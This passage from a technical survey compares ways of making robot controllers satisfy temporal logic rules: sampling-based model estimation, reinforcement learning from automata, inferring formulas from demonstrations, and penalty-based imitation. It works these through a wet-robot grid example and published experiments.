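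Designers can stage hazards instead of waiting for them, for example by rolling a dummy in front of the robot while an expert is driving. But they must think of each hazard beforehand, as they would to write a rule about it, and show enough variations for the policy to learn the general response. A rule such as "stay at least 0.5 m from people" covers all the variations, provided the robot can detect people.

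Training on many tasks may help in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the TRI LBM Team found that policies trained on many tasks and then adapted clearly beat policies trained from scratch on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. Performance still fell on most tasks after the change. The tests covered changes in the scene that make a task harder, so they may not show much about how policies handle events in which they should abandon the task.

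Success rates don't distinguish collisions from harmless failures. In Cowling's 1,340 trials, 48 (3.6 per cent) ended with the arm hitting something: the basket in 25, the table in 19 and the camera in 4. In another 282 trials the arm never started, which also fails the task but is harmless.

### Estimating a model from samples

If the designer already knows how the robot moves, synthesis needs no recordings. More often, the designer knows the possible outcomes of each move but has to estimate their probabilities.

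Suppose the robot tries the upward move from the start cell n times, independently, and slips in a fraction p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that p̂ is far from the true slip probability p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

To estimate p to within half a percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the designer sets ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05 and needs 3.689/0.00005, or 73,778, tries. Halving ε quadruples the number of tries.

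Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, so it requires more tries than necessary for rare events. If p is near 0.01, the normal approximation gives about 1,500 tries for an interval of the same width. However, the designer can fix the larger number from Hoeffding's inequality before knowing anything about p.

A slip matters in two cells of the slippery floor. For 95 per cent confidence in both intervals together, the designer can allow each an error probability of 0.025, which raises the count to 87,641 tries per cell. If both estimates are 0.01, the true values may be as high as 0.015, so the solver plans as if an opponent chose the worst value in each interval. With 95 per cent confidence, the expert's route then has a violation probability of at most 1 − 0.985² = 2.98 per cent, compared with 1.99 per cent if both slip rates are exactly 1 per cent.

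Sampling a hazard means the robot sometimes runs into it, so with real lava these 175,282 tries would destroy about 1,750 robots. A designer would instead measure the slips on a harmless floor of the same material or in a simulator, and the guarantee would then also depend on that floor or simulator being accurate.

The number of tries grows further if more of the model is unknown. The robot has four moves in each of the five cells where it can stand before charging. Estimating all 20 to the same accuracy takes about 2.7 million tries, even if every move has only two possible outcomes. A robot with a continuous state space has no list of cells, so the designer must first choose the regions or the form of the equations.

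### Labels from sensors

The labelling function needs data as well, unless someone can write it by hand. Cowling wrote a simple one to check the trials. It looks for green pixels in a fixed part of the wrist camera's image to detect whether the ball is between the gripper's jaws. It detected the ball there in 462 of the 463 successful trials and in none of the 282 in which the arm never started. The operator's notes contradicted the recordings in 27 of 1,340 trials, so a small program like this can be useful for checking such notes.

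This works because the ball is green and the scene hardly changes. Recognising a person or a wet floor usually takes a classifier trained on many images that people have labelled, and more images to test it. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 299 independent test images, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate per image is below 1 per cent under the same conditions. A robot may classify thousands of images in one run, so it could still make mistakes.

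### Rewards from an automaton

Reinforcement learning skips the separate step of estimating a model. The robot tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to increase the expected total reward. To train the robot to satisfy a temporal logic formula, the designer runs the formula's automaton alongside the robot and bases the rewards on the automaton's state.

On the grid, the policy observes the cell and whether the automaton is in its dry or wet state. It receives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters "charged correctly" and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward then equals the probability of satisfying φ, so the best policy on the slippery floor has an expected total reward of 0.9801, as in the calculation with known probabilities.

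This reward is hard to find by chance, since a robot that chooses its moves at random makes the expert's six moves in one run out of 4,096. The designer can add a bonus for progress, such as drying on the carpet, but if the robot earns the bonus on every visit, it may walk between the water and the carpet forever. Subtracting the same amount whenever the robot gets wet again removes this incentive.

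Many learning algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, which can change the best policy. Suppose a short route takes 4 moves and succeeds with probability 0.9, while a long one takes 10 moves and always succeeds. With γ = 0.95, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 0.73 and the long one 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the algorithm chooses the riskier route. It chooses the long route only if γ is above about 0.983, or above about 0.998 if the short route succeeds with probability 0.99. The designer therefore can't choose γ correctly without knowing something about the probabilities the robot is supposed to learn.

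### Why most LTL formulas have no sample limit

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a certain number of samples can be guaranteed to be enough, with high probability, for a nearly optimal policy only if every run satisfies or violates the formula within a fixed number of steps. Neither G ¬lava nor F charger meets this condition. The number of samples in such a guarantee may depend on the size of the problem and on the accuracy and confidence required.

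For example, a robot might have two buttons that it can press any number of times. Each press of the good button has a small probability p of taking the robot to the charger, and each press of the bad button has the same probability of dropping it into lava. Otherwise nothing happens. With probability 1, a robot that keeps pressing the good button reaches the charger and one that keeps pressing the bad button ends up in lava.

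Until something happens, the robot's data are the same whichever button is the good one. If it has a million samples and p is one in a hundred million, there is a 99 per cent chance that it sees nothing happen and has to guess. Taking more samples does not solve this, because p could be smaller still. If the good button does nothing, the argument applies to the lava rule alone. Alur and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise proved that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee for safety specifications in general.

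A deadline removes the problem. If an event has a one in a hundred million chance of happening on each press, the chance that it happens within 1,000 presses is at most one in 100,000, so choosing the wrong button hardly matters. STL formulas with finite time intervals have such a deadline built in, as does LTL on runs of fixed length.

Extra knowledge about the world can also restore a guarantee. If the designer knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1 per cent, 299 presses without an event are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a button does nothing. A minimum of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 presses. The designer has to justify the minimum from knowledge of the machine, because an outcome may be too rare to appear in the samples.

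### How much practice a current method needs

STL formulas generally have no automaton, so their rewards need a different design. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits a formula into places to reach and conditions to maintain, then chooses a time for each place. For "visit A and visit B within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The robot gains reward for approaching the next place and arriving on schedule, and loses reward for breaking a condition. The policy's inputs include the schedule and flags that record the robot's progress. A second network, the critic, learns to predict which schedules will work.

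They trained on 512 simulated robots at once. If each robot completes one run per round of training, the counts are as follows.

| Simulated system | Steps per run | Training rounds | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | 100 | 1,000 | 51 million |
| Robot arm | 100 | 2,000 | 102 million |
| Quadcopter | 100 | 4,000 | 205 million |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 2,000 | 205 million |

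For the quadcopter, this is about 237 days of flight. A real quadcopter could not collect this much data or survive the early crashes. The simulator produces this data quickly, since each training run took between 5 and 90 minutes, but the designer has to train again for each formula. Although the learning algorithm has no explicit model, the whole process relies on one, because Meng and colleagues wrote the equations of motion for most of their systems.

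Across ten formulas per system, the method satisfied the formula in 87.5 per cent of tests for the moving point, 86.5 per cent for the quadcopter and 61.6 per cent for the four-legged robot. Most of the alternatives stayed below 10 per cent on the last two systems. These rates are higher than those of earlier methods but too low for a safety rule, and Meng and colleagues say the method is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. They also left out formulas with "or" and goals of the form GF, and tested at most five places or times to schedule.

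The moving-point experiments confirm that success depends heavily on the design of the rewards and the memory. Using the robustness of the finished run as the only reward cut the success rate from 89 to 12 per cent. A version with simpler rewards succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Removing its progress flags, which serve the same purpose as the wet-or-dry bit on the grid, reduced success to 48 per cent, and removing the clock as well reduced it to 11 per cent.

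After training, the designer can estimate a policy's safety from complete runs. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, draw N random starting conditions, run the policy from each and note the lowest robustness. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new run will be at least that robust is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this again takes 299 runs, whatever the number of dimensions. The test needs only a simulator that can run the policy.

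They also use this test before training. They start with a hand-built controller, add random changes of limited size to its commands, and check that the runs remain safe. A learning algorithm may then adjust the commands within the same limits to improve performance, and a final test checks the result. This makes learning simpler, but someone has to supply a controller that already works, and the sampled conditions have to match the real ones.

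### Writing and reading formulas

A formula is short, but getting it right takes skill. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues give an example in which a robot must never enter a conference room while it is busy. They print

G busy → ¬conference

where they need

G(busy → ¬conference)

Under the usual precedence rules, G applies only to "busy" in the first version. The formula then means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it at the first step. A robot that starts elsewhere could enter the room during any meeting without violating the formula.

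In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such errors by asking students and researchers to translate between English and LTL. One common mistake was to leave out a G because it seemed implied. Another was to misread U, for example by assuming that φ U ψ permits a run in which ψ never happens.

Leaving out the G in the drying rule on the grid gives

G ¬lava ∧ (water → (¬charger W carpet)) ∧ F charger

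The middle part now applies only at step 0, when the robot is at the start and dry, so it holds automatically. A solver would return the four-move shortcut and correctly report that it satisfies the formula.

Checking a formula by reading it is also unreliable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to accept the rules, so they did worse on the faulty sets, which a check is supposed to catch. Participants who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence. The result weakens a common argument for formulas, that people can inspect them more easily than neural networks.

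Testing a formula on example runs is more reliable than reading it. The version without the G accepts both the expert's run and the wet shortcut, so a designer who knows the shortcut is wrong will notice the mistake at once. The test takes a few minutes, but someone has to think of the shortcut first.

Language models can write the first draft of a temporal logic specification. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model that translated more than 95 per cent of English instructions correctly, after training on less than a tenth of the examples available for each subject area. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model on harder and more ambiguous sentences. The model translated fewer than half of them correctly at first, and more than four fifths after a user corrected its translations of individual phrases.

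These figures come from models that are now three years old. GPT-5.5's results on the synthesis benchmarks suggest that current models handle the logic much better, but those benchmarks gave them a finished formula. A translator has to start from what a person said, and even a perfect translation leaves out any rule the person forgot to mention.

### The inputs side by side

The figures in this table come from the studies and calculations above, and they would change with the task and the accuracy required. The table includes DAgger because it replaces some demonstrations with corrections. Cloning and DAgger don't need a formula during training, but testers still have to decide what counts as a violation.

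| Method | Demonstrations | Interaction with the environment | Model | Labelling function | Formula | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 100 or so for a simple task in one place, about 1,600 for new places | None for training | None | None | None | Recording and filtering runs, then testing the policy |
| DAgger | A first set | Runs of the unfinished policy | None | None | None | Labelling the states that the policy reaches |
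| Synthesis with a known model | None | None | Complete | Yes | Yes | Building the model and labels, writing and checking the formula |
| Synthesis with an estimated model | None | About 74,000 tries for one probability to within half a point, by Hoeffding's inequality | Possible outcomes known, probabilities estimated | Yes | Yes | The same, plus finding a safe way to sample |
| Reinforcement learning from a formula | None | 50 to 200 million steps per formula in *TGPO* | Usually a simulator | Yes | Yes | Building the simulator, designing rewards, checking the formula |
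| Learning around a tested controller | None | Training runs, plus 299 test runs for a bound of 1 per cent | Usually a simulator | Yes, as signals | Yes | Building the first controller, checking the formula |

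## Inferring the formula from demonstrations

A designer who has demonstrations but no formula can use a program to search for a formula that explains the successful demonstrations. A solver then synthesises a controller from that formula, as it would from a hand-written one. Inferring the formula is difficult because many different formulas fit the same demonstrations.

### Why successful runs do not settle the rule

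The expert's run on the grid has the labels ∅, {water}, ∅, {carpet}, ∅, ∅, {charger}. It satisfies φ, but also every other rule in this table.

| Rule | Runs it allows |
|---|---|
| true | Every run, including those through lava |
| F charger | Every run that ends at the charger, wet or dry |
| F carpet ∧ F charger | Runs that visit both, so even a dry robot must go to the carpet |
| φ | Runs that avoid lava, charge, and dry off first if the robot got wet |
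| Exactly these seven labels | The recorded run and any other with the same labels |

Recordings of violations would eliminate the rules at the top. However, in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson point out that it can be unsafe to ask someone to demonstrate a violation, such as dropping a fragile object or crashing into an obstacle.

Testing an inferred rule on new successful runs by the expert does not show whether the rule allows too much, because even the rule "true", which accepts every run, would pass. A method that learns only from successful runs therefore needs another criterion for choosing between rules.

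Bayesian methods express this preference as a prior probability for each formula. They multiply this prior by the probability that the expert would have produced the demonstrations if that formula were the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use this product to search for the most probable formula.

Suppose the expert on the grid has six moves to reach the charger and picks at random among the runs that the rule allows. Five runs reach the charger in time without touching lava, and only one of them visits the carpet. If the rule were only to avoid lava and reach the charger, the expert's run would have probability 1/5. Under φ it has probability 1. Three identical demonstrations therefore favour φ by a factor of 125, enough to overcome a prior that makes the simpler rule 100 times as probable.

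These demonstrations fit φ and the rule "exactly these seven labels" equally well, because with this deadline both rules allow only the expert's run. The choice between them has to be based on the prior or on a demonstration of the task on another map.

For signal temporal logic (STL), a program can instead choose the tightest rule that fits the demonstrations. TeLEx, an earlier program for inferring STL formulas, does this. Suppose a robot's closest approach to a person is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m in three demonstrations. The rule "stay at least c metres away" fits for any c up to 0.7, so the tightest choice is c = 0.7. If the true limit is 0.5 m, the inferred rule is safe but stricter than necessary, and it may prevent the robot from using a narrow passage.

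### Merging the states of an automaton

Watanabe and colleagues infer an automaton directly from a set of label sequences, without writing a formula first. The result is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which assigns a probability to each transition and to stopping in each accepting state. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities along it, and the automaton accepts any run whose probability is above zero. If demonstrators do something often, the automaton gives it a high probability, which the solver later treats as a preference.

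The algorithm first arranges the demonstrations in a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their labels agree. It then merges pairs of states that seem to have similar futures, along with all the states that follow them. On the grid, the expert's run gives a chain of eight states. Merging the states along each stretch of empty labels turns these stretches into loops and leaves four states: before the water, wet, after the carpet, and charged.

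The algorithm may then merge "after the carpet" with "before the water" into a single dry state. The automaton then also accepts a run that charges directly without entering water, although no demonstration showed one. It still rejects the wet shortcut. A single run is therefore enough to recover nearly the same automaton we built from φ.

Merging one more pair of states, wet and dry, removes the drying rule. The water, carpet and empty labels then all become loops on the same state, so the automaton accepts the shortcut.

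Each merge can only add to the runs that the automaton accepts, so how far the algorithm generalises depends on when it stops merging. In the version that Watanabe and colleagues use, higher values of a parameter α allow more merges and give smaller automata.

Merging never introduces a label that the demonstrations lack. Since the expert never touches lava, the automaton has no transition for lava and rejects every run that touches it. However, it would also reject every run that crosses a harmless object with a new label, such as a rug that appears only in a new map.

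### The wet robot, from five demonstrations

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on the original wet-robot task, with the five demonstrations that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had used. With α = 0.4, the automaton required the robot to reach a charger and to visit the carpet first if it had been in water. Learning took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier formula search. They don't mention rerunning that search on their own computer, but a difference in hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speedup of more than 9,000 times.

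The automaton also required the robot to be at a charger one step after leaving the carpet. The task has no such rule, but every demonstration that visited the carpet happened to end this way. On our small grid, the carpet is three moves from the charger and every route goes through water, so a solver given this automaton would report that the task is impossible. More varied demonstrations would remove the accidental rule.

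The earlier formula search avoided this mistake because its language has no "next" operator and so cannot express a rule about the next step. Restricting the language is another way to prefer some rules to others, but it also excludes any true rule that needs the missing operator.

With α = 4, the automaton no longer included the drying rule and only required the robot to reach a charger. Both automata accept all five demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell which setting is better. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of α an open problem and suggest that a designer inspect the learned automaton, which is small enough to draw.

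### Building a known safety rule into the learning

If someone can write down part of the rule, the algorithm can preserve it. Watanabe and colleagues take a safety formula as an extra input and translate it into an automaton. They run each demonstration through this automaton and label each state of the tree with the resulting safety state. The algorithm may then merge two states only if they have the same safety state.

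On the grid, the states between the water and the carpet have the safety state "wet", and the others have "dry". The merge that lost the drying rule is therefore forbidden, while the useful merge of the two dry stretches is still allowed. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if no demonstration breaks the safety formula, the final automaton accepts no run that breaks it, for any value of α.

In the experiment, the safety formula forbade lava and barred a robot that had been in water from charging until it had visited the carpet or stayed out of the water for 10 steps. With this formula built in and α = 4, the learned automaton was small, kept the drying rule and still required the robot to charge.

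A simpler method learns the automaton first and then removes the transitions that break the safety formula. This gives the same safety guarantee, but the algorithm has to rescale the remaining probabilities, which distorts the learned preferences. In the same experiment, this method produced an automaton with 13 states, and its average error in the probabilities of runs was about 22 times that of the automaton learned using the safety formula. With larger samples, using the formula during learning again gave the smallest and most accurate automata, though learning took longer.

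Watanabe and colleagues wrote the protected rule by hand, so the experiment shows that learning can preserve a known rule. Someone who forgets to write the drying rule gets no protection for it. The theorem covers only the safety formula, so the goal of charging still has to come from the demonstrations.

An error in the safety formula can also weaken the guarantee. In another experiment, a robot mixes a cocktail and must never pour the third liquor before the other two. Watanabe and colleagues write this rule as

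G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁))

where o₂ is the third liquor. The formula only forbids the other two in the step immediately after the third. If the robot poured the third liquor, did nothing for one step and then poured the others, it would satisfy the formula in the wrong order.

### Using the learned automaton elsewhere

The automaton refers to labels, not positions or movements, so a solver can combine it with a different map or robot. Watanabe and colleagues did this for several new versions of the wet-robot grid. In one version, lava blocked the way to some chargers, and the robot went to a different one. It also crossed the carpet to avoid the water, as the demonstrators preferred. In another version, the robot could move only diagonally. All the plans satisfied the task without new demonstrations.

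For these tests, they chose an automaton whose probabilities were close to the true ones, which they knew because they had generated the training sequences from a known automaton. A designer who doesn't know the rule could not choose this way, and the accidental rule from the five demonstrations might have made some of the new maps impossible.

In an underwater task, a vehicle had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, preferably the shipwreck first. The algorithm recovered the true structure from 1,000 generated sequences and estimated every probability to within 0.02 of its true value. When Watanabe and colleagues moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the planner visited the fish first, since the order was only a preference. A policy that copied the recorded movements would have sent the vehicle to the fish's old location.

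They also let the fish move and treated them as an opponent. With the synthesised controller, the vehicle completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs against randomly chosen fish behaviour. Synthesis took much longer than learning. On a wet-robot grid with a pedestrian, building the product and computing the controllers took about five minutes.

The method can also learn from inefficient demonstrations if they succeed. For a task in which a robot arm built an arch from three blocks, the data were five quick demonstrations, three that took 1.4 times as many actions, and one that took three times as many. The learned automaton had four states, and the arm built the arch in the quickest way.

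### Inferring a rule from what it cost the expert

The expert on the grid takes six moves to reach the charger, although four would be enough. If the expert wants to arrive quickly, some rule must forbid the shorter run. Chou and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that the cost of a demonstration is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost under the true rule, where δ is a known allowance for imperfect demonstrations. Any cheaper run, with a cost below

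cost of the demonstration/(1 + δ)

must then break the rule.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. A solver proposes a formula of the smallest size that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all the counterexamples found so far.
2. A planner looks for a run that satisfies this formula and costs less than the limit above.
3. If the planner finds one, the algorithm adds it to the counterexamples. If no such run exists, the algorithm returns the formula.

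In the first round on the grid, the solver might propose F charger. With δ = 0, the planner finds the four-move shortcut and the algorithm rejects the formula. With δ = 0.5, a counterexample must take fewer than 6/1.5 = 4 moves, so the shortcut no longer counts as one and the algorithm accepts F charger.

If δ is too large, the algorithm misses rules, and if it is too small, the algorithm may forbid runs that the true rule allows. Chou and colleagues estimate δ by having the expert repeat a task and extrapolating from the costs of those runs to the best possible cost. In a test with 25 imperfect demonstrations, the estimate was 0.008 and the true value was 0.007.

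Their method also works on continuous paths, where the exact regions the formula refers to may be unknown. If a path is locally optimal, any small change that improves it must break a constraint. A bend that no known obstacle explains therefore indicates that the path touches the edge of an unknown region. The method encodes these optimality conditions as constraints in a mixed-integer program and searches for the regions and the formula together.

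In a small test, a path detoured to an unknown rectangle on the way to its goal. TeLEx returned different rectangles depending on where its search started, all fitting the path tightly. Chou and colleagues' method recovered the correct one because only that rectangle justified the detour.

The algorithm provably returns a shortest formula under which the demonstrations are within the allowed distance of optimal, if the language contains one. The proof assumes that the planner always finds a lower-cost run when one exists, and that the demonstrations are locally optimal for the choices the expert made. For robots with complicated dynamics, a faster planner without this property was used, so the algorithm could stop too early. If the cost function is also unknown, the search may never end.

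### Rules that cost nothing to follow

A formula that explains the demonstrations need not be the expert's rule. On the grid, F carpet ∧ F charger already explains all six moves, since no shorter run visits both cells, even through lava. An algorithm that returns the shortest explanation would therefore return this formula or a shorter one, not φ. A robot using the returned formula would avoid lava on this grid only if its planner happened to choose the safe route from several equally short ones.

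To infer the lava rule in this way, the program needs a demonstration in which the expert goes around lava even though crossing it would have been shorter. To infer that only a wet robot has to dry, it needs a demonstration in which a dry robot skips the carpet. The method can learn a safety rule only where breaking it would have made the expert's task easier.

Chou and colleagues show the same effect in a task where a simulated robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. In one building, this order was also the most efficient, and the algorithm failed to learn from a single demonstration there that the coffee machine came before the goal. In another building, the expert had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With one demonstration from each building, the algorithm found the complete formula, and a planner could then use it in a third building.

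The method can also ignore irrelevant details. In a simulated drinks task, a robot arm had to press a tap, pick up a cup and deliver it, keeping it upright once grasped. With δ set at 0.7, the algorithm learned the formula from just two imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task, but this added no cost, and the algorithm left the region out of the formula. Learning took three rounds of about 30 minutes each. The first two formulas omitted parts of the required order, which the counterexamples revealed.

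Learning the regions, the formula and the cost function together took 44 minutes for a simulated quadcopter that had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The algorithm swapped the labels of the building and one of the regions when it had only one demonstration, but recovered the correct formula with two or more.

### A contest between formulas and policies

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) replaces the planner with reinforcement learning, so it needs no explicit model of the robot's movements. It takes demonstrations, a known reward for doing the task, and an environment for training a policy. It outputs a formula in truncated LTL, a logic for finite runs whose basic conditions are thresholds, such as "the distance to the red region is more than 0.2".

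The method, inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), alternates between two searches. One is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of formulas and changes them at random by exchanging parts, replacing or deleting operators, and inserting new ones. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, its score is the share of runs by previously trained policies that violate it, with a penalty for long formulas.

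Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can under the best formula. If the formula is too weak, this policy takes a shortcut that the expert avoided. Its runs join the earlier ones, and the genetic algorithm searches for a formula that excludes them too. On the grid, a policy trained only to charge quickly would find the wet shortcut, and the genetic algorithm could then exclude its runs by adding the carpet to the formula.

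The alternation resembles the search for counterexamples, but it offers a weaker guarantee. Cho and colleagues cite another paper for the game's convergence, and note that the formula is often suboptimal after a limited number of rounds. They therefore select the formula whose policy best matches the expert's actions. The policy receives a penalty for violations, which discourages them but does not rule them out.

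The experiments compared ILCL with five other methods on four simulated tasks. Three of these methods learn constraints on single states and actions, so they cannot represent rules about the order of events. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, imitate the expert with policies that divide the task into stages.

In the training environments, ILCL violated the true rule least often on all four tasks. On a navigation task with red, green and blue regions, its violation rate was at most 32.5 per cent. Cho and colleagues report that this is 50.4 per cent lower than the rate for Hier-AIRL, the best baseline.

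In new environments, the baselines violated the rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on a surface-wiping task, where it often got stuck at the starting point. ILCL again had the lowest violation rates, but it still violated the rule in 63.3 per cent of runs on a task of inserting a peg into a tilted hole. Most of these violations were slight, and a run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at even one time step. Cho and colleagues also attribute the violations to the penalty method, which can accept violations in exchange for more reward.

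To judge the formulas separately from the policies, they kept only runs that satisfied a learned formula and counted how many broke the true rule. These are the results for one formula per task, with the expert's reward set to 1.

| Task | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
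| Press on the surface only between two points | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Insert the peg while keeping contact | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

A perfect controller for the second formula could therefore still break the true rule often. The formulas also show where some of the errors lie. For the first task, the method learned

(G(red > 0.205) ∧ blue > 0.267) U (green < 0.081)

where each colour stands for the distance to that region. The thresholds are close to the true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. But the rule about red is inside the "until", which holds immediately if the robot starts at green. On such a run, the formula no longer forbids red at all. The formula for the second task has a similar gap, since a robot that starts at red satisfies it without visiting green or blue.

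Cho and colleagues also used a learned formula on a real robot arm. The demonstrations covered holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, but the arm inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. Each new hole needed a new policy, which took four hours and up to 10,000 steps of practice on the arm.

### What a correct controller inherits from the inferred rule

Synthesis adds no evidence that the inferred rule is right. If the rule allows too much, the solver may find an unsafe run that the expert never took but that scores better on its objective, as it would with the automaton learned at α = 4. The solver may also report that an ordinary task is impossible if the rule is too strict.

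Cloning's bound on the added violation probability also covers rules that nobody has identified, but it holds only under the conditions of the demonstrations. An inferred rule can carry over to another building or robot, but none of the three methods bounds the probability that it is the rule the expert followed.

A designer can reduce the risk of an overly permissive rule by joining the inferred rule to hand-written safety rules with "and", so that the solver has to satisfy both. The designer can also look at runs that the rule accepts but no demonstration contains, especially the lowest-cost ones, since a solver that minimises cost will choose those. On the grid, the wet shortcut would be the first such run for F charger, but the designer would still have to recognise it as a bad run.

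Checking more formulas does not help if the labels omit a fact the rule depends on. In their comparison, Cho and colleagues gave every method the measurements that the true rules use. Suppose instead that the grid's designer had no label for the carpet. The labels for the expert's run would then be ∅, {water}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {charger}. A robot that goes from the junction to the corridor, back to the junction and on to the charger would produce the same labels but arrive wet.

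## Training an imitator with a formula

A designer who has a formula can use it while training a policy on demonstrations. The demonstrations show how to carry out the task, and the formula adds a rule that they break or don't make clear. Training can use the formula as a penalty, as a way to rank the demonstrations, as a plan for switching between learned motions, or as a test that finds mistakes to correct. Each method produces one fixed policy for one formula. Penalties and rankings can improve only the measured success rate. Switching between motions and correcting mistakes can also come with a proof, but the proof holds only under conditions that a real robot may not meet.

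### Adding a penalty to the imitation loss

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a network that takes the starting position of a robot's hand and the positions of nearby objects, and produces a path. The network outputs the weights of a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that pulls the hand smoothly towards a goal while the weights shape the path. With M demonstrations, training minimises

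(1/M) Σ (D_i + η C_i)

where D_i is the mean squared distance between the learned path and demonstration i, C_i measures how badly the learned path breaks the formula, and the constant η sets the weight of the penalty.

C_i resembles STL robustness with its sign reversed, except that it is never negative. A condition a ≤ b contributes max(a − b, 0). "And" and G take the largest penalty among their parts, and "or" and F take the smallest. A path that satisfies the formula therefore has a penalty of 0, even if it only barely satisfies it.

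Suppose a demonstration passes a person at 0.4 m and the rule requires 0.5 m. If the learned path passes at distance d, training minimises

(d − 0.4)² + η max(0.5 − d, 0)

With η = 0.1, the best distance is 0.45 m, which still breaks the rule. With η = 0.2 or more, it is exactly 0.5 m, which meets the limit with no margin, so any later error can cause a violation.

Innes and Ramamoorthy smooth the maximum and minimum with a parameter γ. The smooth minimum can be lower than the true minimum, which can hide violations of "eventually". If ten points on a path each have a penalty of 0.01 for missing a place the robot must visit, the smooth minimum with γ = 0.005 is −0.0015, although the robot never gets there. A penalty of zero guarantees satisfaction of the formula only in the limit as γ goes to 0.

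The experiments used random curves on a plane as demonstrations. The table gives the average penalty. Training on a single demonstration was repeated 20 times for each rule. The columns for new inputs come from networks trained on 100 demonstrations and tested on 20 other inputs.

| Rule | One demonstration, imitation only | One demonstration, with penalty | New inputs, imitation only | New inputs, with penalty | New inputs, with penalty and search |
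|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two objects | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed limit | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

With the stated γ, the smooth maximum of 100 points is at least 0.023, so many of these scores are too small to be smooth maxima. They are probably exact maxima. If so, the paths trained on one demonstration still exceeded the speed limit of 0.015 by 0.009 on average, or 60 per cent. Imitation became less accurate under every rule, most of all when the path had to visit two objects.

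The last column shows the results when training includes a search for inputs that cause violations. For each training example, the program moves the inputs by up to 0.01 in the direction that brings the path closer to breaking the rule, then updates the network using the penalty at the altered inputs. The search helped most with the band, where Innes and Ramamoorthy suspect that few training curves crossed the edges. The search score is zero for any violation, so the search does not favor worse violations over slight ones.

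### Why a low average penalty does not bound the worst case

A designer can't tell from an average penalty how many runs break the rule. An average of 0.01 over 100 runs could mean that every run breaks the rule by 0.01, or that one run breaks it by 1.

For the rule about avoiding an object, the scores do show a minimum number of violations. The squared distance to the object must be at least 0.1, so no path can have a penalty above 0.1. The best network's average penalty of 0.0192 over 20 inputs adds up to 0.384, so at least four of the 20 paths broke the rule, and all of them may have.

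Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a penalty of at least c by the expected penalty divided by c. Any penalty above zero is a violation, so c can be arbitrarily small and the inequality gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation.

The designer can change this by adding a margin. If the path must stay between 0.25 and 0.75, the designer can train the imitator to keep it between 0.27 and 0.73. The path then breaks the original rule only if its penalty under the tighter rule is above 0.02. If the expected penalty were 0.0002, the probability of that would be at most 1 per cent. Twenty test inputs are far too few to establish an expected penalty that low, because one bad path in a thousand could raise it considerably.

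Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried the method on a PR-2 robot that poured rubber ducks from a cup into a container. People controlling the robot remotely often tipped the cup too early, so the added rule was not to tip it until it was close to the container. The penalty, which is not a count of spilled ducks, fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot achieved this partly by moving the cup towards the container sooner, so the rule stopped applying earlier.

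The printed formula for this rule has the form

G far → upright

where the robot needs

G(far → upright)

The printed formula holds for every pour that ends close to the container, no matter how early the cup tips. The original demonstration had a penalty well above zero, so the program probably used the correct version. Manganaris and colleagues made the same mistake in their conference room example.

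Recent work still uses penalties with the same weakness. For example, Cho and colleagues used such a penalty in 2025 to train policies under an inferred formula.

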